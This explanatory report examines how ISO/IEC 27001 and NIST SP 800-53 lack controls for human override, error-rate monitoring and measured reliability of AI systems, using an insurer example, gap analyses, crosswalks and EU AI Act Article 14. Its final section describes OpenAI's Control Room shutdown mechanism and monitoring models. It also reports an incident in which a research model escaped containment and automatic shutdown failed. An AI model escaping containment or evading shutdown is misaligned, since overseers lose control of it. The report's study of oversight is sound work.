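# Human override, error rates and reliability: the AI controls that information security standards lack

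## What do management system standards and security control catalogues do?

Information security standards set out how an organisation should protect the information it holds and the systems that process it. Banks, hospitals, software firms and government agencies use them to organise their work, and many hire an outside auditor to certify that they conform to one. When such an organisation adopts an AI system, the same rules apply to it as to the organisation's other software. Those rules cover theft, tampering and breakdown at length, but contain little about whether a person can overrule the AI system, how often its outputs are wrong, or how reliable measurements show it to be.

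A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its policies, risk process, checks and improvement, but not for how a product performs. A control is any measure that changes a risk, such as a rule, a technical barrier or a check. A control catalogue is a published list of controls that an organisation chooses from. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, is a management system standard with a control catalogue in its Annex A. NIST SP 800-53, from the United States, is only a control catalogue.

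### How a management system standard works

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) build their management system standards on one outline. Their drafting directives fix the clause numbers, clause titles, core definitions and some identical text (ISO/IEC, 2021). The committee writing a standard can add sub-clauses and text for its own discipline but cannot change this structure, as the British standards body BSI explains. ISO/IEC 27001, which specifies an information security management system (ISMS), and ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies an AI management system (AIMS), therefore have parallel clauses, and a company can operate both as a single system.

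*Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (ISO/IEC, 2022) is the current text of ISO/IEC 27001. Clauses 1 to 3 give the scope, references and terms. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, and an organisation must meet all of them to claim conformity. Under clause 4, the organisation decides what the system will cover and whose requirements it will meet. Clause 5 makes top management responsible for setting a policy and assigning roles. Clause 6 covers planning, and clause 7 covers resources, competence and documents. The organisation carries out its plans under clause 8, checks the results under clause 9 and corrects the problems it finds under clause 10.

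The whole management system is based on risk. Under clause 6.1.2, the organisation writes down its risk criteria, including how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks "associated with the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability" of its information, names an owner for each, estimates their consequences and likelihood, and ranks them. Under clause 6.1.3, it decides how to treat each risk, determines all the controls it needs to do so, and compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. The risk owners approve the resulting plan and accept the remaining risk.

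The organisation uses this comparison to produce a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for including them, and whether each is in place. It also gives a reason for every Annex A control that the organisation has left out. For example, a software firm without its own premises might exclude the control on cabling and explain why.

Once the controls are running, internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the ISMS conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has implemented and maintained it. The organisation must choose auditors who are objective and impartial, and top management reviews their results. If an auditor finds a nonconformity, meaning a requirement that the organisation has not met, clause 10.2 obliges the organisation to correct it, deal with the consequences, look for the cause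 and for similar cases elsewhere, and then review whether the correction worked. The organisation repeats its risk assessment at planned intervals, or when something significant changes.

Management system standards can be applied to almost any risk, but they set very few numerical requirements. Under ISO/IEC 27001, the organisation decides what to monitor and measure, and its objectives must be measurable only "if practicable". According to the standard's introduction, internal and external parties can use it to assess whether an organisation can meet "the organization's own information security requirements". An organisation therefore cannot fail an audit for making too many wrong decisions if it has never set a limit on them.

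### The two catalogues

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 93 controls in four groups. Most are one sentence long, and the list fills eight pages.

| Group | Number of controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 37 | access rules, supplier agreements, incident planning |
| People | 8 | background checks, security training, remote working |
| Physical | 14 | entry controls, clear desks, secure disposal of equipment |
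| Technological | 34 | malware protection, backup, logging, cryptography |

The controls come from a companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, which adds roughly a page of detail to each. The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 had 114 controls. In 2022 the drafters merged many of them and added eleven new ones, none specific to AI. The new controls, listed by the certification body DQS (2022), include threat intelligence, cloud services, web filtering, data masking and secure coding.

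The American catalogue, SP 800-53, is far longer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published the fifth revision as *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). It sorts its controls into 20 families, from access control to supply chain risk management, and they fill more than 350 pages. Each control comes with a discussion and a list of related controls, and many have enhancements, which strengthen the basic measure. The stated aims are to make systems harder to penetrate, limit the damage when an attack succeeds, keep systems resilient and protect people's privacy.

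SP 800-53 has no counterpart to the Statement of Applicability, because NIST removed the selection process from the catalogue in 2020 so that engineers, software developers and business owners could each use the controls in their own way. According to NIST, the companion volume SP 800-53B provides three security baselines and one privacy baseline, which are ready-made selections of controls. It also gives guidance on writing an overlay, which adapts a general control catalogue to a particular technology or use by selecting, changing and adding controls. NIST revises the catalogue in small steps, and an August 2025 release added one control and two enhancements. NIST also publishes a table that matches SP 800-53 to ISO/IEC 27001, but warns users not to assume that matched entries are equivalent.

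### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Both catalogues protect the same three properties of information, which are defined in ISO/IEC 27000, the overview volume of the ISO series. The Slovenian standards institute, SIST, has made the draft of the newest edition public as *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025). Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes. Availability means that authorised ones can access and use it on demand. Integrity is the "property of accuracy and completeness".

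A hypothetical case tests that last definition. An insurer's AI system decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 4% of them (400) wrong, refusing some claims that the policy covers and paying others that it excludes. Nobody has attacked the system, no data have leaked, and it is always available, so confidentiality and availability are intact. Whether integrity is intact depends on what "accuracy" means, because a letter that refuses a valid claim is inaccurate in ordinary English.

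In information security, "integrity" has a narrower sense. Clause 6.1.2 directs the organisation to risks of a *loss* of integrity, so the information must have had integrity to begin with. If the insurer's database holds each decision exactly as the model produced it, no integrity has been lost, even when a decision is wrong. Integrity would fail if a clerk mistyped the sum or an intruder changed "refuse" to "pay", because the record would no longer match what the system decided. It would also fail if an intruder tampered with the model's training data. A model that draws the wrong conclusion from correct, unaltered data has failed in a different way.

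NIST's online glossary lists some two dozen definitions of *integrity* from the US agency's publications, and nearly all concern alteration. SP 800-53, for example, uses "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". One older definition, which NIST took from the US Department of Defense, compares data with their source documents, but data that faithfully copy a mistaken document would satisfy it.

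The glossary also makes an exception for satellite positioning and similar services, where integrity is a measure of how far users can trust the information to be correct. It includes the system's ability to warn them in time when they should not use the data. Engineers in that field defined the word to cover correctness because a wrong position can wreck a ship even if it is transmitted unaltered. The general security catalogues did not adopt this meaning.

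The ISO text leaves some room for argument. The draft that SIST published describes the harm an organisation can suffer when information "lacks or loses integrity", and "lacks" could include information that was wrong from the start. An insurer could cite that phrase to treat wrong decisions as an integrity risk, but it would find no control in Annex A designed for that purpose. None of the 93 controls contains the words "error", "accuracy" or "reliability". "Overriding" occurs once, in control 8.18, which requires the organisation to restrict utility programs capable of overriding system and application controls. That control treats overriding as a danger, but a claims handler needs the power to override a bad refusal.

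Several controls come close to covering the quality of a system's decisions. Under control 8.15, the insurer keeps logs that will show what the system decided and when, but not whether the decision was right. Control 8.16 requires monitoring for anomalous behaviour, but it is meant to detect possible security incidents, and a model that has been wrong 4% of the time since its first day shows no anomaly. Control 8.32 requires changes to information systems to follow a change procedure, but does not require anyone to compare error rates before and after a new version. Control 5.22, on suppliers, probably comes closest, because it covers "service delivery" as well as security practices. An insurer that buys its model from a vendor could use this control to review the quality of the decisions, but the control sets no measure of quality, and an auditor would have no ground to insist on one.

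The insurer can thus honestly pass a careful audit of all 93 controls while it decides 400 claims a month wrongly. NIST defines information security as protection from *unauthorized* access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The wrong decisions fall outside that definition because the insurer authorised its system to decide claims.

### What "missing" means

ISO/IEC 27001 allows the insurer to add its own controls. Under Note 1 to clause 6.1.3, "Organizations can design controls as required, or identify them from any source." Note 2 calls Annex A a list of possible controls, and Note 3 in the 2022 edition adds that the list is not exhaustive and that organisations can include other controls if needed. *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, from the American standards institute ANSI, shows that the 2013 edition still called Annex A a "comprehensive list",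 so the 2022 wording is looser, perhaps deliberately. The newest overview volume, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), lists ISO/IEC 27002 under the heading "Candidate necessary information security controls". A control missing from ISO/IEC 27001 is therefore only missing from the default list, and organisations may still adopt it.

The default still matters because of how the Statement of Applicability works. An insurer that decides against web filtering (control 8.23) must write down why, but it can decide against any limit on wrong claims decisions without recording a reason, because Annex A has no such control. A control from outside the list enters the statement only after the organisation has judged it necessary, and the risk assessment behind that judgement covers losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The notes are limited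 in a similar way, since in 2022 the drafters changed "controls" to "information security controls" in Notes 2 and 3. Note 1 kept the broader word, but it belongs to a step that treats information security risks.

Under clause 4.2, an insurer identifies the parties with an interest in its ISMS and decides which of their relevant requirements, including legal ones, it will address through that system. If a regulator or a large corporate client demands a limit on wrong decisions, the insurer can choose to include it. The limit then becomes one of the organisation's own requirements, and the internal auditors must check it like any other. This step is optional, so a competitor with the same certificate may not have taken it.

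The default list could change, because the committee responsible for ISO/IEC 27002 has begun revising that standard and has asked its members which controls are missing. According to a committee member's account in ISO27001security's *Generic infosec controls*, about 4% of the committee's roughly 800 experts replied, and AI governance and security were among the most popular suggestions. The member expects drafting to take several years after a meeting planned for March 2027.

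Three additions would be directly relevant to the insurer's 400 claims. The first is human override, in which an authorised person rejects, replaces, reverses or stops what an AI system does. It is one part of human oversight, which covers all the arrangements by which people watch, understand and intervene in the system's operation. Error-rate monitoring means repeatedly measuring, while a system is in use, what share of a defined set of its outputs is wrong by a stated criterion. Measured reliability is a figure, with its uncertainty, for how consistently a system performs as required under stated conditions.

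An override gives a claims handler the authority and the means to reverse a bad refusal when she spots one. But she sees one file at a time, and her employer cannot learn from one reversal how many other bad refusals there were. The example stipulates the 4% rate, but a real insurer would have to measure it by checking a sample of decisions against the correct answers. Even then, a rate of 4% in an ordinary month does not show how well the system will work after a storm, when thousands of unusual claims arrive in a week. The insurer also needs a reliability figure for those conditions.

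## Which AI assurance requirements do studies find missing?

Since 2024, researchers, consultants and software vendors have done gap analyses, which compare security standards with lists of what an AI system needs and identify the needs the standards leave unmet. Most of the analyses that cover more than security find that the standards require little human oversight of AI and do little about wrong outputs. Many of these analyses contain mistakes, so their scores and percentages are much less reliable than their descriptions of the gaps.

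### Four frameworks scored in 2024

McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024) published one of the first of these analyses, *From COBIT to ISO 42001*. They examined whether four frameworks were ready for large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The frameworks were ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 and COBIT 2019. CSF 2.0 lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve, and COBIT 2019 is a framework for governing an organisation's information technology. They did not assess SP 800-53, but suggested it for future work.

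They divided security work into seven areas, such as incident response and staff training. For each area they listed what an LLM could do, what could go wrong, and which articles of the EU AI Act applied. In incident response, for example, an LLM could detect and report incidents automatically, but it could also misclassify them. They then gave each framework a pass or a fail on three questions per area, for a total of 84 verdicts. The questions were whether the framework left room for using LLMs, whether it covered the risk, and whether it was ready for the Act.

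The researchers reached the verdicts themselves, then gave their reasoning, with passages from the frameworks, to two language models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. If either model's output contradicted their analysis, they restarted it, even when the output seemed to be a hallucination (fluent but false). Once both models' outputs supported the analysis, two outside experts in security governance reviewed the result. If the experts rejected it, the lead author went back to reading the frameworks.

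| Framework | Leaves room for using LLMs | Covers LLM risks | Ready for the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST CSF 2.0 | 5/7 | 1/7 in the preprint, 2/7 in the journal | 2/7 |
| COBIT 2019 | 6/7 | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 7/7 | 2/7 | 3/7 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 7/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |

Every framework accommodated LLMs better than it controlled their risks. ISO/IEC 27001 passed in two risk areas, staff training and policy checks, and failed in the other five. None of the four frameworks passed on misleading content, the risk that McIntosh and colleagues paired with process automation. They name human oversight, validation and compliance as the critical deficiencies, and found that no framework had adequate controls against hallucination. They propose confidence scores and uncertainty estimates for LLM outputs, checkpoints where people validate those outputs, disclosure about training data, and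 continuous tests for bias. At the insurer described earlier, such a checkpoint would have a claims handler validate the model's output before a refusal letter is sent.

The scores are unreliable, because three totals in the journal version do not match the passes printed above them. CSF 2.0 has one pass on risks but a total of two, and four passes on room for LLMs but a total of five. ISO/IEC 42001 has three passes on the AI Act but a total of four, apparently because its policy and compliance checks are praised in the text but that area is marked as a fail in the table.

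A pass also did not always mean the same thing. COBIT 2019 passed in six areas of AI Act readiness because of its general objectives for oversight and risk management, while CSF 2.0 failed in some of the same areas because its provisions were not specific to AI. As a result, COBIT, a general IT framework, scored two points higher than ISO/IEC 42001, which was written for AI. The paper acknowledges that pass-or-fail scoring oversimplifies.

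McIntosh and colleagues also worked from texts that were still changing. Their preprint of February 2024 used drafts of both the AI Act and CSF 2.0. The journal version of June 2024 refers to the released CSF 2.0 and the Act's enactment, but keeps article numbers from the draft law. For instance, it cites Article 70 on protection against data breaches. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (Pötsch, 2024) says that Article 70 of the enacted law concerns the national authorities that supervise the Act. McIntosh and colleagues also read Article 17 as a duty to appoint cybersecurity officers, whereas Pötsch cites it for the duty to run a quality management system.

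Their references to ISO/IEC 27001 have a similar fault. They name the 2022 edition but cite controls under A.12, A.14, A.16 and A.18, which are numbers from the 2013 edition. Annex A of the 2022 edition ends with group 8, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists that edition's incident management controls as A.5.24 to A.5.28. The mix-up probably made little difference to the score, since none of the controls added in 2022 is specific to AI, but it leaves some doubt about which edition they scored.

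The two rounds of checking add little confidence because the authors repeated the analysis until both models and both experts accepted it. The number of disagreements along the way would have been more informative. Some evidence also suggests that software struggles with this kind of judgement. In *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (2026), an automated system compared the security policies of two organisations with 1,007 controls from SP 800-53. Experts generally agreed with the gaps it identified, but partial coverage remained hard to assess and results varied between models. Many of the 84 verdicts also concern partial coverage.

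The description of the gap still holds, and anyone can check it by reading Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001. However, the paper is not entirely consistent about the gap. Its conclusion credits the standard with strengths in "human-centric validation" of LLM outputs but names no control that requires it.

Their definition of hallucination also makes the missing control harder to write, because it includes outputs that are culturally incoherent or depart from mainstream values, as well as false ones. An insurer can check a refusal against the wording of the policy, but would struggle to count culturally incoherent letters as errors because two reviewers may never agree on which letters fit that description.

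McIntosh and colleagues propose a one-year plan for the bodies that publish the frameworks. A task force would analyse the gaps in the first quarter and begin revising in the second, starting with hallucination. It would test the drafts in selected organisations in the third quarter and release the new versions in the fourth. They acknowledge that the work could take longer, as the revision of ISO/IEC 27002 probably will.

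### Later comparisons

Two years later, *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) compared the same four frameworks and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a guide to managing the risks of AI systems. It identified ten causes of failure from earlier literature on public bodies adopting AI, and rated each framework's coverage of each cause as full, partial or none. Full coverage required explicit operational controls or accountability structures.

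The cause closest to human override is "opaque AI decisions". It covers outputs whose reasoning nobody can follow, officials who accept those outputs without scrutiny, and citizens who cannot understand or challenge the result. ISO/IEC 27001, CSF 2.0 and COBIT all received "none" for this cause, while the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 received "full". ISO/IEC 27001 received "full" only for two familiar security subjects, supply chain exposure and data sovereignty (keeping data within approved countries). The study's recommended remedies for opaque decisions are explainability standards, audit trails and human oversight checkpoints.

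The ten causes do not include the system simply making wrong decisions. An agency could explain and log every decision its system makes and still not know how many benefit claims the system had wrongly refused. The nearest cause is alert fatigue, in which false alarms from AI security tools exhaust the staff who check them. This is an error-rate problem, and all five frameworks received "none" for it.

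Salahuddin and colleagues based the ratings on their own judgement and left expert interviews and case studies to future work. Their "none" for ISO/IEC 27001 on opaque decisions is easy to accept, because its Annex A contains nothing on the subject. Their "full" for the AI RMF needs better support, because it relies on an "Explain function", and the framework has only four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage), as they say themselves. They also cite one AI RMF item as GV.OC-04, but NIST numbers the items in the form "Govern 1.1". Finally, they conclude that no framework addresses the "governance vacuum", in which no department is responsible for how staff use AI, although they rate all five as partial on it.

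The findings of a gap analysis depend heavily on the list it starts from. Pötsch compared IT-Grundschutz, a German security catalogue compatible with ISO/IEC 27001, with a framework for AI security from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and then proposed four new modules, on AI governance, data, models and platforms. Like the ENISA framework, the modules concentrate on security, and Pötsch's descriptions of them don't mention human override or a count of wrong outputs. Someone who read only this analysis could conclude that better security would close the gap.

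*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compares a broader list of AI risks with 18 documents on AI. Ten of them have a match for its reliability category. Some of the other eight are standards on a single topic, such as transparency, so the omission is understandable. Still, an organisation cannot assume that an AI standard covers reliability.

Several recent analyses concern AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves using other software. *SentinelAgent* (2026) matches 20 controls from SP 800-53 to the risks that arise when agents delegate work to one another. Some transfer easily, such as least privilege (AC-6), which can limit an agent, like a human user, to the access a task needs. Separation of duties (AC-5) normally prevents one person from completing a sensitive operation alone. The *SentinelAgent* version instead requires at least two agents, so the rule can be satisfied without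 any person taking part.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reviews a US Department of Defense guide that matches AI threats to CNSSI 1253, a selection of security controls for national security systems. Several threats have no applicable control, including the behaviour that emerges when many agents coordinate and the manipulation of confidence scores. The lack of a control for manipulated scores is a problem for McIntosh and colleagues' recommendation to use confidence scores as a defence against hallucination.

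Practitioners have run into the same gaps. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes a pilot in which a team prepared a security monitoring product for an EU law on the security of digital products. The product used an LLM to help respond to attacks, and ordinary controls on access and change management did not cover the human's role in that process or drift in the model's behaviour. An auditor would therefore want evidence of a tested kill switch, a plan for rolling back changes, and an explicit limit on what the model could do unattended. However, the team found that missing paperwork was more common than missing controls. Most controls existed, but nobody had approved the policies or indexed the evidence.

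*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) adds that the two kinds of failure affect each other. For example, poor human oversight can lead to a loss of data integrity, and security frameworks are badly equipped to handle such links. BSI also says that over-reliance on automation and unclear decision-making fall outside the scope of ISO/IEC 27001. BSI has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells certification to the newer ISO/IEC 42001 and makes the claim in a list of reasons to consider that standard. The same list cites the AICDI Corporate AI Governance Report 2025, which found that only 13% of companies had a policy to help ensure human oversight of AI.

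### How mappings go wrong

Organisations that hold one certificate often want to know how much of the work they did for it counts towards another. They check this with a mapping, or crosswalk, a table that matches the controls in one standard with those in another. Several mappings between the security catalogues and ISO/IEC 42001 are online, and some are badly wrong.

Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 — SP 800-53 Coverage* estimates how well SP 800-53 covers each of 37 ISO controls, averaging 53%. That average is meaningless because many of the controls on the page are not the ones ISO published. Their titles are quite different from those in a crosswalk hosted by NIST, which is based on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

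| Control | Title given by Open Security Architecture | Title in the crosswalk hosted by NIST |
|---|---|---|
| A.2.4 | Monitoring, measurement, and review of AI systems | Review of the AI policy |
| A.7.4 | Data labelling and annotation | Quality of data for AI systems |
| A.9.2 | Human oversight of AI systems | Processes for responsible use of AI systems |
| A.9.3 | AI system user interaction | Objectives for responsible use of AI system |
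| A.9.4 | Restriction of AI system autonomy | Intended use of the AI system |

An insurer that trusted the page would believe that ISO/IEC 42001 has a control named "Human oversight of AI systems", and might then take a supplier's certificate as proof that people can override the supplier's model. The page also omits the data preparation control (A.7.6). Open Security Architecture calls its percentages informed estimates and tells readers to have qualified assessors validate them.

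Its notes on SP 800-53 are more useful, because a reader can check them against the catalogue without relying on the ISO titles. According to these notes, SP 800-53 has rules on access and user behaviour but does not require human review of automated decisions or a way to override them. Its monitoring is meant to find security events and vulnerabilities, so it would not detect a model becoming less accurate. Its tests do not check a model's accuracy. It restricts which functions a system can use, but sets no confidence level below which an AI system must pass a case to a person.

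Percentages can mislead even when the titles are right. TheArtOfService's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023* puts coverage at 16%, while its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 vs NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5* gives 82% for the same pair in the opposite direction. Coverage depends on direction because a long list may match most controls in a short one while many of its own controls go unmatched. But the company's figures are inconsistent in both directions. In the first, it reports 98 directly mapped controls out of 300, which would be 33% rather than 16%, and 222 gaps, which would bring the total to 320. In the second, it counts 71 directly mapped controls in a standard that it says has 38.

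Individual matches can be wrong as well. TheArtOfService's *ISO 27001:2022 vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023* pairs "classification of information" with "quality of data for AI systems". Classification records how sensitive a file is, and a correctly classified file can still contain many errors. The company says it has not reviewed these candidate mappings, and offers to build a reviewed crosswalk for $299.

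An official listing only partly protects against errors in a crosswalk, because the conditions in NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* require a listed crosswalk to reflect the AI RMF accurately but do not require the same accuracy for the other document. The ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk also contains mistakes, such as titling B.2.2 "AI policy" in one row and "Customers" in another.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) points out that most crosswalks match one control with another and pay too little attention to differences in legal status, whom the rules govern and what counts as a risk. A mapping can then fail without anyone noticing. For example, a security team uses "monitoring" to mean watching for signs of an attack, while someone responsible for the quality of decisions uses it to mean watching for wrong ones.

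### The gaps in the two catalogues

The table below lists the gaps in ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53. Besides override, error-rate monitoring and measured reliability, it includes validation before use and limits on autonomy. Validation before use means testing whether a system is accurate enough for its purpose before it goes live. Limits on autonomy restrict what a system may do without a person's approval.

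A requirement is "covered" if a control demands it for the AI system's decisions, "partly covered" if following the security controls as written will achieve some of it, and "absent" if following them will achieve none of it. These marks are judgements about the published lists and do not measure how well an organisation carries out its controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts that the software company SolarWinds held an ISO/IEC 27001 attestation throughout the period when its system for building software was compromised.

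Neither catalogue fully covers any of the five requirements.

| Requirement | ISO/IEC 27001 | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|
| Human override | Absent. No control gives staff the power to reverse a system's decision. | Absent. Access controls determine who may use a system, and SC-24 determines the state it enters after a failure. Neither provides for reversing a decision. |
| Error-rate monitoring | Absent. Control 8.16 monitors for security incidents, not for wrong decisions. | Absent. Continuous monitoring (CA-7) tracks security and privacy, and does not compare outputs with correct answers. |
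| Measured reliability | Absent. Backup and redundancy keep a system running whether or not its decisions are right. | Absent. SI-13 asks for the average time until a component fails, which measures breakdowns and not wrong decisions. |
| Validation before use | Partly covered. Controls 8.29 and 8.32 require security tests and a change procedure, but no test of accuracy. | Partly covered. Developers must test a system (SA-11), but the catalogue does not ask them to measure a model's accuracy. |
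| Limits on autonomy | Partly covered. Access rules and segregation of duties limit what a system can reach, but not what it decides within its permissions. | Partly covered. Least privilege (AC-6) and least functionality (CM-7) limit a system's access and functions. No control says when it must hand a case to a person. |

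## What would a human override control have to require?

Neither ISO/IEC 27001 nor SP 800-53 has a control that lets a person overrule an AI system's decision, but the EU AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act is the fullest legal statement of what human override involves, and a control could take most of its content from it. The control would also need to specify details that the Act leaves open, such as how fast an override must work and who does the system's work while it is off.

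### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

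- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

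The insurer's claims handler needs both the knowledge and the powers on this list. Even with the power to reverse refusals, she won't know which ones to reverse if she can't see the policy wording. If she has to ask the IT department to change a refusal she knows is wrong, she can't override it herself.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) describes four conditions for effective oversight, taken from earlier research. Epistemic access means overseers know enough about the system and the consequences of stepping in. Causal power means they can change what the system does. Self-control means they are in command of their own actions, which fatigue or threats can prevent. Fitting intentions means they want to do the job properly. Article 14 covers knowledge and power in detail but contains little about tiredness or motivation. An insurer that pays handlers by the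 number of files they close gives them a reason to leave the system's decisions alone, even if its software meets every point on the list.

Article 14 would also be hard to audit. Overseers must have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article sets no deadline for a reversal and no test for the stop button. It concerns what people are *able* to do, so an insurer could meet it without anyone ever overriding a decision. It requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, which may not be enough to resist it. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers catch a system's errors in practice.

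### Four kinds of override

An authorised person can override a system at different moments, with different effects.

| Kind | What the person does | Example at the insurer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Accepts or rejects an output before it takes effect | A handler reads each refusal before the letter goes out | It slows down correct decisions too |
| Correction afterwards | Replaces an output that has already taken effect | A handler changes "refuse" to "pay" and sends a new letter | The claimant has gone without the money in the meantime |
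| Reversal | Undoes what the system has done | A handler reinstates a policy that the system cancelled | Some effects are permanent |
| Shutdown | Stops the system from producing more outputs | A manager halts all automated claims decisions | Earlier decisions stand, and correct ones stop as well |

Article 14 requires approval before action in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. For other high-risk systems, overseers must be able to disregard an output, but this power is useful only if they see the output before it takes effect. If the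 insurer's system sends its own refusal letters, the handler can only correct refusals afterwards.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists the technical gaps that can put a system in breach of the AI Act. It records an override gap unless people can disregard, override and reverse outputs, and each of the three works independently and within the system's operational response time. An organisation with one kind of override may otherwise assume that it has the others. The paper treats missing alerts, poor interfaces and inadequate information for overseers as separate gaps.

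Two experts used the list to label 41 questionnaire answers about nine AI systems. Gaps were most concentrated in human oversight, where one system had all five listed types. The sample is small, and a questionnaire records only what an organisation reports about itself. Driouich and colleagues point out that some features, such as whether the interface is adequate, can be judged only when a system is running or has been tested.

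Shutdown is a particularly poor substitute for the other kinds of override. If the insurer's manager shut the system down because of its 400 wrong decisions a month, she would also stop the 9,600 right ones.

### What the nearest security controls lack

The controls closest to human override in the two security catalogues determine who may act and what happens when a system fails, but not who may overrule the insurer's system if it wrongly refuses a claim without malfunctioning.

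Segregation of duties, control 5.3 in ISO/IEC 27002, corresponds to AC-5 in SP 800-53. According to STIGViewer's *Separation of Duties*, AC-5 addresses the abuse of authorised privileges and makes it harder for someone to do harm without an accomplice. The insurer might use it to bar the staff who manage access to the claims system from its audit functions. Segregation of duties limits what each person can do, whereas an override control has to give someone an additional power.

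Dual authorisation, AC-3(2), comes closer. myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* requires two authorised people to approve privileged commands or other actions that the organisation chooses before the system can execute them. The insurer could apply this rule to refusals, so that either approver could block a bad one by withholding approval.

However, nothing in AC-3(2) prompts the insurer to make that choice, because NIST intended the control to reduce insider threats. The control does not require the approvers to check whether the decision is right, or give them a way to substitute a better one or change one that has already gone out. Article 14's rule on biometric matches also requires two people, but they must verify the match itself.

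SP 800-53 does require approvers to judge correctness when someone changes a system. Under CM-5(4), which *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces, two qualified people must approve and implement changes to selected components. They need enough expertise to tell whether each change correctly implements what the organisation approved. At the insurer, they could check that staff had installed a new version of the claims model correctly, but they would not check the refusals it then issued.

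The other three controls concern abnormal conditions. Safe mode (CP-12) is meant for systems that support critical functions, such as air traffic control and nuclear power plants. The organisation decides in advance when the system will limit itself to certain operations, and a person can also activate this mode by hand. Open Security Architecture matches CP-12 to the abilities listed in Article 14. The match is reasonable for the stop button but not for the power to reverse an output. A manager who put the claims system into safe mode would restrict its work on later claims but would not reverse the bad refusal.

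SC-24 (fail in known state) requires the organisation to list types of failure and the state the system must enter after each one. According to myctrl.tools, the control is meant to prevent a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and to keep a failed system from injuring people or destroying property. When the insurer's system refuses a valid claim, every component is working. Adding "wrong decision" to the list of failures would help only if the system could detect its own wrong decisions, and a system that could do that could usually avoid issuing them.

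Fail-safe procedures (SI-17) also start from a failure, such as a loss of communications between critical components. According to Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, they include alerting operators and telling them what to do next, such as shut down processes, restart the system, call a designated person or do nothing. Under this control, operators wait for an alert, but a wrong refusal triggers none, so the handler has to be able to act on her own judgement.

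SC-24 and SI-17 are still useful for shutdown, because Article 14 requires the system to halt in a safe state. If a manager stops the claims system after it makes a payment but before it records the payment, the insurer may pay the same claim twice. SC-24 requires the system to preserve information about its state, which staff could use to find half-finished claims.

### How fast can a person stop a model?

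OpenAI reports that its central system for tracking and stopping research jobs halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, includes the system among the company's safeguards from training to release, and its *Control Room* describes the system in more detail.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Control Room works. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly, and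 OpenAI is working to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research jobs on frontier models, but its services for customers have separate arrangements.

This is a strong shutdown design because it does not depend on the model's cooperation. But the 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitoring system decides to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in September, a person at OpenAI acknowledged an alert about a research model within three minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody stopped the job by hand until about two and a half hours later.

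A time limit on the decision can reduce such delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before that incident, includes one for highest-priority alerts. The company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore do not have to prove that the model is doing harm before they stop it.

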